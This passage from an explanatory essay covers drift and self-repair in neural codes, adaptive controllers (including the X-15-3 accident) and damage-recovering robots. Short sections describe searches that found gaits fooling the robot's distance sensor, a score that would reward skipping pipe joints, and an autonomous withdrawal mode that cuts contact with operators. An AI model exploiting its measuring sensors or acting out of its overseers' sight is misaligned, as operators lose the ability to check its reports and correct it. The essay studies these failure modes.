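Rule and O'Leary added two mechanisms. In the first, the readout neurons competed to be active, which kept them spread over all the places, but two neurons could still swap places. In the second, fixed connections between the readout neurons stored the pattern in which they should fire together, and when a neuron departed from this pattern, the others corrected it. With this internal model, the readout stayed much more stable while the inputs completely changed their preferences ten times.

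This result depends on Rule and O'Leary's assumption that the fixed connections do not drift. The assumption has some support, since neurons in movement-related parts of the brain keep their preferences for long periods. The simulation does not explain how such connections form or how the brain would update them. In a chip, the fixed connections would be a stored reference that engineers would have to protect from both drift and further learning.

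More recently, *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) combines the two approaches. One rule follows the main patterns of activity in a network without supervision, even as those patterns change. The rule that connects the patterns to an output still needs an external target signal. Activity alone helps mostly with following how a code moves, which is a separate problem from knowing what the code should mean.

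### A changed code or a changed world

*Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) examines an ambiguity that affects any readout relying on activity alone. When a population's activity changes, either the neurons have begun to represent things differently or the world has changed. The goggle experiment shows how similar the two can look. The neurons adapted as if the mice had moved to a world with lines of only one orientation, although the mice were in the same cage and only the lenses were new.

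Micou and O'Leary wanted to know how well the best possible readout could resolve the ambiguity. They simulated neurons that each prefer one direction, and gave a decoder the correct preferences on the first day only. On each later day, it had to work out the new preferences from the neurons' activity. It chose the list of preferences θ that made this expression as large as possible:

log g(X, θ) + Σᵢ log f(θᵢ, θᵢ′)

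The first term measures how well the preferences explain the day's activity X, mainly through which neurons tend to fire together. The second measures how plausible each neuron's preference is, given the previous day's estimate θᵢ′. The decoder therefore needs both the activity and some knowledge of how neurons usually drift.

Micou and O'Leary compared two kinds of drift. In gradual drift, every neuron's preference moved a little each day. In sudden drift, most neurons kept their preferences exactly and a few jumped to new ones at random. They set the rates so that a fixed decoder would become almost useless after the same number of days under both. The adaptive decoder stayed accurate far longer than the fixed one with either kind of drift, but it always did better with sudden drift.

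A small shift in a neuron's preference is hard to distinguish from noise in the recordings, so the decoder can err by ignoring a real shift or by adjusting to noise. Each day's estimate starts from the previous day's, so these errors accumulate. A large shift stands out because the neuron suddenly fires together with different neurons. The neurons whose preferences have not changed then provide a reliable reference for finding the shifted neuron's new preference. More neurons help in both cases, since the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of neurons.

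Real brains seem to show both kinds. Micou and O'Leary used changes over time in the firing of pairs of neurons to estimate that sudden jumps made up 73.6 per cent of the changes in the maze recordings and 57.8 per cent in recordings from the visual cortex, each with an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points. They call these findings preliminary. The animals were also doing different things in the two experiments.

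A neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold, so gradual changes in its synapses can make a response suddenly appear or vanish. The same may happen in a chip with thresholds. A sudden change in the pipeline vehicle's behaviour could come from a conductance that had been declining steadily for months, and an operator who looked only for a recent fault would miss it.

### Consistent but wrong

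Activity alone cannot settle which way the whole set of preferences points. How often two neurons fire together depends on the angle between their preferred directions, and this angle stays the same if both turn by the same amount. Three neurons are enough to show the problem:

| | A | B | C | Angle A–B | Angle B–C | Angle A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0° | 40° | 100° | 40° | 60° | 100° |
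| B jumps | 0° | 200° | 100° | 160° | 100° | 100° |
| All turn by 30° | 30° | 70° | 130° | 40° | 60° | 100° |

In the second row, both angles that involve B have changed and the third has not, most likely because B jumped. A and C could instead have turned together while B stayed still, but two neurons would rarely jump by exactly the same amount. In the third row, every preference is wrong by 30 degrees, but the angles between them have not changed. If all directions are equally common in the world, no amount of recording would reveal the error.

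Even when neurons drift independently, the whole set turns slightly. Suppose each of 100 neurons shifts at random by about 3 degrees a day. Most of the shifts cancel, but their average moves by about 3/√100, or 0.3 degrees. These daily averages also partly cancel over time, and after 400 days the whole set has typically turned by 0.3 × √400, or 6 degrees. A decoder designed for gradual, independent drift treats the average turn as zero each day, so it misses this movement even if it measures every angle between neurons perfectly.

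With 10,000 neurons, the turn would be 0.6 degrees. Extra neurons do not help if one cause affects them all alike, because a common turn of 0.1 degrees a day would add up to 40 degrees over the same period. Sudden drift is safer because the neurons that have not moved preserve the original direction from one day to the next. But eventually every neuron will have jumped at least once, and the decoder will have worked out each one's new position from neurons it had placed earlier.

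This kind of error occurred in Rule and O'Leary's simulations of a circular environment. The readout with an internal model slowly rotated, even though its neurons kept firing in the right pattern relative to one another. This did not happen in a T-shaped maze. Unlike a circle, a T looks different when rotated, so its shape helps fix which neuron belongs to which place.

Self-maintenance that preserves only the relations between neurons can therefore entrench errors. Suppose the pipeline vehicle represents the direction of the pipe with a ring of such units, and its repair routine checks whether the right units are active together. If ageing shifts the direction that every unit represents by 30 degrees, the routine finds no fault. If one unit later returns to its original, correct direction, the routine treats it as faulty and shifts it to match the others again. The code stays consistent,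 but the vehicle steers 30 degrees off course.

A single sighting of a beacon in a known direction could reveal the turn, and the vehicle could then correct the whole ring at once because the relations between the units are still right. Another part of the same vehicle could provide this check only if it had not adapted to the ring in the meantime. In their 2019 review, Rule and colleagues propose that brain regions keep their codes consistent by predicting one another's activity and correcting the differences. This would reveal a change in one region, but if the other regions adjusted to match it, they could all represent the same wrong direction.

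## Adaptive controllers: how self-tuning can drift towards failure

An adaptive controller can drift towards failure even if it stores its settings as exact digital numbers and follows its learning rule without error. Such a controller monitors a machine's performance and adjusts the strength of its own corrections. Engineers use one where fixed settings would not suit all conditions, as in an aircraft that climbs from dense air into near vacuum. Slow, unwanted change in the settings is called "parameter drift". By the definitions used here, parameter drift is designed learning because the rule specifies every step, although an ageing part may cause the error that the rule responds to.

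### A gain that can only rise

Suppose the pipeline vehicle uses an adaptive controller to keep its distance from the pipe. Let x be its error in position, u the push from its thrusters and d the push of a steady current:

dx/dt = ax + u + d

u = −kx

dk/dt = γx²

The number a describes how the vehicle would move without control. If a is positive, any error grows by itself. The gain k determines how hard the thrusters push for a given error. The designer does not know a, so the third equation raises k while any error remains, and γ determines how fast.

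In still water, where d is zero, the rule works, and γx² + (k − a)² stays constant. If a and γ are both 1 and the vehicle starts with x = 2 and k = 0, the constant is 5. The error shrinks to zero, and the gain settles at 1 + √5, or about 3.24.

In a steady current, the gain never stops rising. It cannot fall, because x² is never negative. It cannot level off either, because at any fixed gain k above a, the error would settle at d/(k − a), which is not zero and would push the gain up again. The rule responds to any error by strengthening the correction, but no finite gain can remove the error that a steady current causes.

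If adaptation is slow, the error stays close to d/(k − a) while the gain changes, so

dk/dt ≈ γd²/(k − a)²

Multiplying both sides by (k − a)² and integrating from a time when k − a was small gives

(k − a)³ ≈ 3γd²t

With γ = d = 1, k − a is about 3 at time 9, 6 at time 72 and 9 at time 243. The error at those times is 1/3, 1/6 and 1/9, so the vehicle holds its position better and better.

Now suppose that a is zero and the thrusters respond 0.2 seconds late, a delay the designer's equations leave out. The loop is then stable only while the gain times the delay is less than π/2, which limits the gain to 7.85. The gain reaches this limit after about 161 seconds, when the error is smaller than it has ever been. Above the limit, each correction is too late and too strong, so the vehicle swings back and forth more and more widely. The larger errors make the gain rise faster. If γ were 400,000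 times smaller, the gain would take about two years to reach the limit, and the inspection records would show steady improvement until shortly before the failure.

An operator could read the gain k directly from a digital controller and see it rising. They could not identify the cause from the rise alone, because a weakening thruster also leaves larger errors, which drive the gain up. Freezing the gain and measuring how far the vehicle moves for a given thruster command would help to distinguish the two causes.

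### How the weakness came to light

In the late 1970s several groups proved that their adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs relied on ideal conditions. Bo Egardt showed in 1979 that even a small, bounded disturbance could make such a controller unstable. The argument became heated after Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues presented simulations, first at conferences and several years later in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985).

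Their simulated machine behaved mostly like the simple one in the controller's model, but it also had some fast internal dynamics that the model omitted. The controller adjusted two gains:

u = k_r r + k_y y

Here r is the commanded output and y is the measured output. In one run, the command was constant and a small regular oscillation disturbed the output. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, while k_y drifted until the system became unstable. The same thing happened with a command of zero and a constant disturbance, but the output stayed calm for much longer first.

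The update rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the products over time. When a disturbance enters both the error and the signal, their product does not average to zero, so the sum keeps growing. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. In the one-gain example, the time to reach a given gain is likewise proportional to 1/d². Filtering out nine-tenths of a disturbance would therefore make the failure take a hundred times as long, but would not prevent it.

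A second kind of failure was much faster. When the command or the disturbance oscillated at a frequency where the unmodelled dynamics reversed the effect of the correction, the oscillation reinforced itself. In one run the system failed within 20 time units, although both gains were still at values that would have been safe if held constant.

Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, explained the slow failure differently. A constant command provides enough information to determine only one setting, and the controller was adjusting two. In the simulated machine, a constant output matches the command whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. The starting gains, 1.14 and −0.65, nearly satisfy this condition. Gains of 17 and −16.5 satisfy it exactly but are close to the limit of stability, which the machine's equations put at a k_y of about −17. The disturbance pushes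 the gains along this line, much as bias pushes the resistor circuit's settings along a free direction. Here, though, the drift eventually ruins the trained task.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that this slow instability does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. An engineer who froze the gains during the calm period and tested the controller would find it stable.

Some adaptive systems fail and recover repeatedly, a pattern known as bursting. Brian Anderson analysed it in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). During quiet operation, the signals contain too little information to hold the controller's settings in place, so the settings drift until the loop becomes unstable. The resulting oscillation carries enough information for the controller to identify better settings, and the loop settles until the next burst.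 An operator who examined the settings just after a burst would find them in good order. Bursting can result from insufficient information combined with random disturbance, but *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, by Åström, also covers deterministic mechanisms.

### Remedies and their costs

Three common remedies alter the learning rule. A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. A leak continually pulls the gain back towards zero or another chosen value. A cap keeps the gain from passing a fixed limit. In the table, a is zero and γ is 1, and each remedy is set to stop the gain at 5 when d is 1. With the thruster delay, the vehicle becomes unstable when the gain exceeds 7.85.

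| Remedy | Rule for dk/dt | Final gain if d = 1 | Final gain if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x² | No limit | No limit |
| Dead zone | x² while the error exceeds 0.2, otherwise 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Leak | x² − 0.008k | 5 | 7.9 |
| Fixed limit | x² until k reaches 5, then 0 | 5 | 5 |

The dead zone works only if the designer has a good estimate of the largest disturbance. When the current doubles, the gain moves toward 10 and passes the point of instability before it gets there. A wider dead zone would be safer but would leave larger errors uncorrected. A dead zone that switched learning off completely would also stop the hardware drift in the resistor circuit, but not in phase-change memory.

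In *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, Ioannou and Kokotovic proposed a more robust rule, now known for its leak term. Its guarantee is weaker than the exact tracking promised by the original proofs. If the system starts close enough to the desired behaviour, its signals end up in a region around that behaviour, whose size depends partly on the unmodelled dynamics. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) treats parameter drift as one of five possible kinds of instability. Another comes from adapting too fast, so removing drift alone does not make a controller safe.

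A leak also erases settings that the machine still needs. In the still-water example with a = 1, the gain had stopped at 3.24. With the leak from the table added, the gain falls below 1 after about 150 seconds, because the error is almost zero and nothing opposes the leak. The vehicle is now unstable, but the error is so small that it takes a long time to become visible. Roughly 390 seconds after the start, the error jumps to about 0.85 before the gain recovers. With slight noise, the burst would come sooner and be smaller. Later bursts shrink, and the error eventually settles near 0.09, compared with zero without the leak. *On tuning leakage for performance-robust adaptive control* (1989) similarly concludes that the leakage constants must suit the unknown machine and its surroundings to avoid bursting.

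Some designers reduce this drawback by applying the leak only in directions about which the current data give no information. The leak then opposes movement in those directions and leaves the well-determined settings alone. But someone still has to choose the value the controller returns to. If engineers fix that value at launch, it is an external reference, though it may not suit a machine that has changed since.

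Fixed limits on the parameters give the firmest bound in the table. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a smooth version of this method tolerates unmodelled dynamics in linear machines whose full internal state the controller can measure. The designer has to know the safe range, and ageing can shift it up or down. If the thruster delay grew from 0.2 to 0.35 seconds, the vehicle would become unstable at a gain of about 4.5, below the permitted maximum of 5. If ageing instead cut the thruster's push to a fifth, the vehicle would need five times the gain to respond as before, which the limit would not allow.

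The fourth remedy changes the input. A signal is persistently exciting if it keeps varying enough to determine every setting that the controller adjusts. For a list of measured signals w(t), this means that some window length T and some positive number α satisfy

∫ (vᵀw(s))² ds ≥ α

for every direction v of length one and every time window of length T. If the inequality fails in some direction, the data barely constrain the settings there. A constant command constrains one setting, and a sine wave can constrain two, because the controller must match both its size and its timing. In Åström's account, a sufficiently slow and strong sine wave replaces the line of equally good gains with a single point.

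The cost is continual movement that the task does not require. The pipeline vehicle would have to sway on purpose, which uses energy and blurs its pictures of the joints. Rohrs and colleagues also warn that an input can satisfy the usual definition and still cause instability, since a fast oscillation excites the dynamics that the model omits. Nor would swaying help the one-gain controller, because its rule answers every error with a higher gain. The method needs a rule that can move the settings either way. (Some damaged robots likewise choose test movements to diagnose themselves.)

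Åström suggests monitoring the input where nobody can guarantee that it will be varied. When it carries too little information, the controller can add a small test signal or stop adapting. Rohrs and colleagues recommend keeping a controller of known stability in reserve. This backup would have to suit the machine's current condition, so one tested only at launch might no longer be adequate.

### The loss of X-15-3

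An adaptive controller contributed to the accident that killed Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force on 15 November 1967, though not through slow parameter drift. The three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Adams was flying X-15-3, the only one with the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

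*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) explains how the MH-96 set its gains. The system filtered its own control signal to pick out the frequencies at which instability would first appear. It lowered the gain if oscillation at those frequencies exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. This kept the response as strong as stability allowed in both thick and thin air. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry.

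Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight to the second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases X-15-3 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre begins; it exceeds the specified angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
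| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small jets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The electrical fault came first, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that it triggered the accident and left Adams without reliable control while the fault lasted. Managers did not class the experiment as critical to flight, so they had not required environmental tests of it.

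Failures on the ground and in the cockpit then let the situation get worse. Telemetry became erratic as soon as the arcing began, and a member of the ground team reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem, but the flight controller kept assuring Adams that he was on course. Two seconds after Adams reported the spin, the controller asked him to bring in his experiment. One cockpit instrument had two display modes, and the evidence suggests that Adams, under extreme workload, responded to it as if it were in the other mode. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground team had ended the mission when the malfunctions became clear.

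The adaptive system contributed most clearly to the accident after the spin. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. Seven seconds after the aircraft came out of the spin, it entered such a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and the loads broke up the aircraft. The design relied on Adams, who was overloaded, to disengage the MH-96 when he took direct control, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

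The MH-96 could lower its gains, and its designers meant them to stay close to the edge of stability. The high gain did not build up unnoticed over a long time, as k did in the pipeline vehicle. Both systems still ran the risk of operating near that edge, where performance is good but little margin remains for a fault.

Dydek and colleagues give the adaptive system a larger role. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the combined pitch and roll surfaces. The simulated heading drifted to about 15 degrees, as in the accident, and the aircraft later left its planned path, spun and developed a limit cycle. In his thesis on the same simulation, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007), Dydek found that the oscillations prevented the system from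 adjusting its gain correctly. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

The simulation shows that such a loss of control could have led to a similar flight, but not that this loss occurred. The 80 per cent loss on one surface was an assumption, whereas the real disturbance affected several systems and ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulation also replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller, so it could not include his misreading of the display or the reassurances from the ground.

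The team then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that accounts for the limits of the control surfaces and has a proof of stability. With this controller, the aircraft completed the flight despite the same simulated fault. Dydek and colleagues infer that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The result supports only the narrower claim that the new controller copes with the fault they chose to simulate.

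## Robots that recover from damage: repair with and without a diagnosis

An adaptive controller can retune a strategy that still works, but a robot that has lost part of a leg may need a new way of walking. It can diagnose the damage and plan around it, or try other movements until one works, without identifying what broke. Both approaches can restore performance, but only the first gives the operator an account of what has changed.

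### Competing models of one body

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated the first approach on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The robot used self-models, which are simulations of its own body, and began without knowing how its parts were joined. It followed these steps:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
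2. A search program produces 15 candidate self-models that fit the recording.
3. The program looks for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the candidates to fit all the recordings so far.
5. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a gait that moves it forward. The robot then walks with that gait.
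6. If the sensors later give unexpected readings, the cycle starts again from the best existing model.

The experimenters compared this method with two versions that used random movements, running each 30 times. The method found the correct body plan in 13 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the random versions, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage was clearer after the lower part of one leg had come off. The remaining length was 9.7 centimetres, and the method's estimates were off by an average of 2.2 centimetres, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the random versions. Using the revised model, the robot found another gait and kept moving forward.

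The robot had no way to compare its model with its body. Runs in which the candidate models agreed more closely tended to produce more accurate models, but candidates can also agree because they all leave out the same thing. After the damage, the program could change only the limb lengths in its models, so it could describe a broken leg correctly but not a loose joint or a slippery floor.

In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) tried their own version of the 2006 method on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. This version found no working gait for the damaged robot, and each run took about 250 minutes, nearly all of it computing. Some failures came from models with the wrong body shape, and others from the "reality gap", the difference between how a gait performs in simulation and on the real robot. Koos and colleagues were also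 testing a competing method of their own, and their robot was more complicated, so the result shows that the 2006 method was hard to extend but does not refute the original experiment.

### A map of gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, took the second approach with a similar six-legged robot. They did most of the computing before any damage occurred:

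1. A program simulates 40 million variations of gait on the undamaged robot. It sorts them by how much of the time each leg touches the ground and keeps the fastest of each type. The resulting map holds about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds, and takes about two weeks to compute.
2. During a mission, a large enough drop in performance starts the search for a new gait.
3. The robot selects the gait with the highest predicted speed, with a small bonus for gaits whose speed is uncertain.
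4. It walks with that gait for a few seconds and estimates its speed with an onboard camera.
5. The program corrects the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
6. The search stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed now predicted for any gait in the map. Otherwise it returns to step 3, up to a limit of 20 tests.

After the first test, the correction in step 5 is approximately

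new prediction = old prediction + s × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

where s is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for gait A, 0.30 for the similar gait B (s = 0.9) and 0.25 for the very different gait C (s = 0.1). The robot has lost a leg that A and B both rely on, and A reaches only 0.05. The prediction for B then falls to about 0.06 and the one for C to about 0.22, so the robot tries C next. One test has ruled out a whole family of gaits, although the program contains no description of the missing leg.

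Cully and colleagues ran 240 trials of the method on the physical robot, 40 in each condition. The table compares the median speeds, in metres per second, with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
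| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with damage, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight tests. It reached the limit of 20 tests in only two of the 240 trials. The same method helped a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage, usually in less than half a minute.

Under the stopping rule, the speed a gait must reach to end the search falls as the search goes on. In the example, a gait must reach 0.29 metres per second at the start, but 0.22 is enough once the best remaining prediction has fallen to 0.24. This makes recovery quick, but if the robot reports only that the search succeeded, the report won't show how much speed it has lost.

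Searching for a better score can also exploit errors in the sensor that measures it. In several of the 2013 experiments, one of the simpler search methods found gaits that made the onboard system greatly overestimate the distance covered. The method Koos and colleagues proposed avoids this by keeping a fixed model of the undamaged robot. It steers the search away from any gait whose measured distance differs greatly from the model's prediction, whether the cause is a broken leg or a misleading camera. This model serves as an external reference, but it becomes less useful as the real body becomes less like it. When the robot lost a hind leg, about half of the test gaits made it tip over.

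### A weak leg or a slippery floor

Suppose a six-legged robot normally covers 30 centimetres in a test walk, and today it covers 27. Its front right leg may have weakened to 40 per cent of its normal strength, or the floor may be slippery, so that every leg loses a tenth of its push. If each leg contributes equally and the robot measures only distance, that distance in centimetres is

D = 5g(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆)

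where s₁ to s₆ are the strengths of the legs (1 for a healthy leg, 0 for one held off the ground) and g is the grip of the floor (1 when dry). The weak leg gives 5 × 5.4 = 27, and the slippery floor gives 5 × 0.9 × 6 = 27. The table adds a third explanation, that all the legs have weakened slightly.

| Test movement | Front right leg at 40% | Slippery floor | All legs at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walk | 27 cm | 27 cm | 27 cm |
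| Walk with the rear left leg lifted | 22 cm | 22.5 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Walk with the front right leg lifted | 25 cm | 22.5 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Press down with the front right leg to tilt the body | 2° | 5° | 4.5° |

Repeating the normal walk would never distinguish between these explanations. Lifting the rear left leg hardly helps, because measurement error can easily hide a difference of half a centimetre. Lifting the suspect leg is a much better test, because a robot with one weak leg loses little by walking without it.

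No walking test on this floor can distinguish a slippery floor from a general weakening of the legs, because the formula contains only the product of grip and strength. Pressing straight down can separate them because it hardly depends on grip, although the robot would need a good tilt sensor to detect the half-degree difference. (An adaptive controller needs a persistently exciting input for a similar reason.) The robot could also walk on a floor the operator knows is dry. It would cover 30 centimetres there if the original floor was slippery, and 27 if its legs had weakened.

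A robot that chooses tests on which its candidate models disagree would find the useful ones only if those models include slippery floors. If the models describe only leg strength, the one with all legs at 90 per cent fits every walk perfectly, and the robot would record a change in the floor as damage to its body.

This difficulty affects a more recent self-modelling robot. Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, use one inexpensive motion sensor to find which leg parts a six-legged robot has lost. Their program simulates robots with different parts missing and looks for the one whose body rotates most like the real robot's, which takes less than ten minutes. They warn that slippery or uneven ground, sensor noise and timing errors can make a wrong model fit better than the correct one, and they filter the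 signals to reduce the problem.

The program uses a recording of the robot's normal walk, because random test movements could damage the robot further. In the example, the normal walk is the only movement for which all three explanations predict the same distance. The robot's rotation would provide more information, since a weak leg on one side tends to turn the robot, but a slippery patch under that side would turn it too. Farghdani and colleagues' model also treats each part as either present or missing, so it could not describe a leg at 40 per cent strength.

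The robot with the map of gaits would not need to settle the question. Cully and colleagues showed that their method also adapts to slopes, so it could probably find a gait for a slippery floor too. But suppose the new gait covers 28 centimetres on both slippery and dry floors. When the floor dries, the old gait would cover 30 centimetres again, but the robot would keep the slower gait because that gait's performance has not dropped. An operator could easily mistake this lasting change in behaviour, caused by a temporarily slippery floor, for wear.

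### Newer self-models and self-repairing circuits

Researchers now build self-models of soft machines, whose materials wear and vary much more than metal joints do. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) made a soft robot wrist from six flexible plastic lattices. A camera inside tracks how the wrist bends, and a neural network estimates the forces on it. Cutting or melting part of a lattice changes its stiffness and makes these estimates wrong.

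Avtges and colleagues first trained the network on lattices with known damage, then selected 30 representative damage states. To adapt, the program finds the weighted sum of the 30 corresponding predictions that best matches the true forces. Adapting the whole wrist took a minute of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. In one test, a robot arm used the wrist to follow a curved surface by touch. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85 per cent of the path. After the experimenters burned one lattice and cut another, the wrist failed before the end of the path without adaptation, but stayed in contact for 85 per cent of it once the program had adapted.

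The 30 weights describe how the wrist now responds, but they do not identify what happened to it. The method rightly makes no distinction between damage and repair, because a repaired wrist also needs adapting. Lattices that the experimenters had cut and glued were about 9 per cent stiffer or softer than when new. The program also needs an external reference, either a true force signal or an object of known weight. If the force sensor had drifted, the wrist would learn to reproduce the sensor's error.

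Robots that build self-models from camera images depend on the camera in a similar way. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur and noise made such models less accurate and impaired recovery from damage. Cleaning the images before modelling restored most of the performance. Without that step, an ageing lens could make a healthy body appear to have changed. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after deployment, describes a robot that identifies its own body in a camera view by checking which body moves when it sends a command. Even after this check, a weak response to the command could still have several causes.

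Digital circuits can also repair themselves without a diagnosis. In *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) simulated circuits of a few hundred logic gates, each with a small table that determines its output. A trained program adjusts each table using information from the gates wired to it. When errors scrambled some of the tables, the program restored more than 99.99 per cent of the output bits, even after more damage than in training. In another test, the researchers permanently disabled a tenth of the gates, and accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent.

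The repaired circuits computed the right answers with different tables, even when the original ones could have been restored. An engineer who compared the tables would find large changes that had no effect on the output. For a small adding circuit with eight inputs, the engineer can confirm this by testing all 256 input combinations. Nobody can test a learning machine in every situation it might meet, so two configurations that give the same test results may still behave differently elsewhere, as the resistor networks did on tasks they were not being trained on.

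### A separate estimate of health

All these methods respond to poor performance, so successful compensation can hide wear until no good alternative remains. The ageing-aware design of Chin and colleagues avoids this by estimating hardware health from models of how materials fail, separately from task performance. It gives power, sensing, memory and computation each a score from one (healthy) to zero (failed). A falling score with steady performance would suggest to the operator that the machine was compensating for wear. Falling performance with steady scores would point to the surroundings or something the machine had learned, though neither pattern would be proof.

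As the scores fall, the vehicle moves from normal operation to saving resources, and then to a planned withdrawal with only its essential functions running. Chin and colleagues want to prevent the vehicle from attempting tasks that its worn hardware can no longer do, but also from retreating while the hardware is still useful.

The proposed framework is supported by simulation but has not been tested on a machine in service. Chin and colleagues report that a simulated marine vehicle without such monitoring performed well early in a long mission and then steadily deteriorated, but they give no figures. The four scores leave out legs and thrusters. Even with a score for each leg, a model of ordinary wear would not predict the effect of hitting a rock, so the robot would still need a test movement.

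Chin and colleagues say their warning about unauthorised choices applies especially to the planned withdrawal. They compare the danger to accidents in which pilots misunderstood which mode an aircraft's automation was in. Before anyone uses such a system where safety is critical, they want clear criteria for each change of mode, safe defaults and human confirmation of serious decisions. Their design makes this harder because the vehicle saves energy during the final withdrawal by communicating less often, so operators would have the least contact with it when its choices most needed checking.

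The operator of the pipeline vehicle would also have to consider that it might be staying three metres from the pipe and skipping joints because its health scores had fallen and it was saving its remaining capacity. If a drifting sensor had caused a low score, this behaviour would still look like sensible caution. The operator could find the mistake only if the vehicle had recorded each score and the decisions based on it.

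### The goal stays fixed

The methods differ in what they accept as correct, and this determines which changes they can repair and which they can hide.

| Method | Standard of correctness | What it can correct | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing self-models (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson) | Sensor readings from chosen movements | Damage that one of the candidate models can describe | A change in the floor or a sensor, recorded as damage to the body |
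| Map of gaits (Cully and colleagues) | Measured speed | Damage that leaves a usable gait in the map | The cause of the damage and the loss of a better gait |
| Adaptive soft wrist (Avtges and colleagues) | True forces or a known weight | Changes in stiffness | An error in the reference |
| Self-repairing circuits (Barylli and colleagues) | A specified function | Scrambled tables and some dead gates | Changes that affect only untested inputs |
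| Ageing-aware design (Chin and colleagues) | Models of how hardware wears | Plans that worn hardware cannot carry out | A wrong health estimate that looks like caution |

None of these methods checks whether the machine is pursuing the right goal. The walking robots' designers wrote the goal, moving forward as fast as possible, into the score. In the experiments of Koos and colleagues, the recovered gaits strayed 10 to 20 centimetres from a straight line, mainly because the score rewarded distance but not straightness. If the pipeline vehicle's score counted only the length of pipe it passed, skipping joints would raise the score, and a search for better behaviour could preserve the skipping.

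All of these machines also store the goal separately from the parts that wear out, so a broken leg does not change the instruction to walk forward. In a mortal computer, the same ageing material might store both the skill and the standard for judging it. A repair routine could then restore performance on a goal that had drifted.

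## Ashby's homeostat and later robots: preferences in a self-maintaining machine

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with no task except to keep four magnets near the middle of their range. When a magnet strayed too far, the machine changed its own connections at random until the magnet came back. The measure of its success was therefore its own condition, whereas the walking robots were judged by their speed.

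### Four magnets and a table of random numbers

Each of the four units had a pivoted magnet whose position determined the current the unit sent to the others. Pushing one magnet disturbed them all, and they swung back and forth in response to one another (British Library, 2016). Each unit also had a stepping switch, called a uniselector, that set how the unit's connections worked. Each uniselector had 25 positions, wired to values from a table of random numbers, so the four together offered 25⁴, or 390,625, settings (Strix Research).

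The magnets' positions represented essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for a system to survive or work. When a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch stepped to a new position at regular intervals until the magnet returned. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby argues that in an animal such a trigger must lie between the normal state and the true limit, so that behaviour changes before harm occurs. He also notes that each new trial differs from the last but does not tend to be better, and that the process stops at the first trial that brings relief.

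### One disturbance and many possible recoveries

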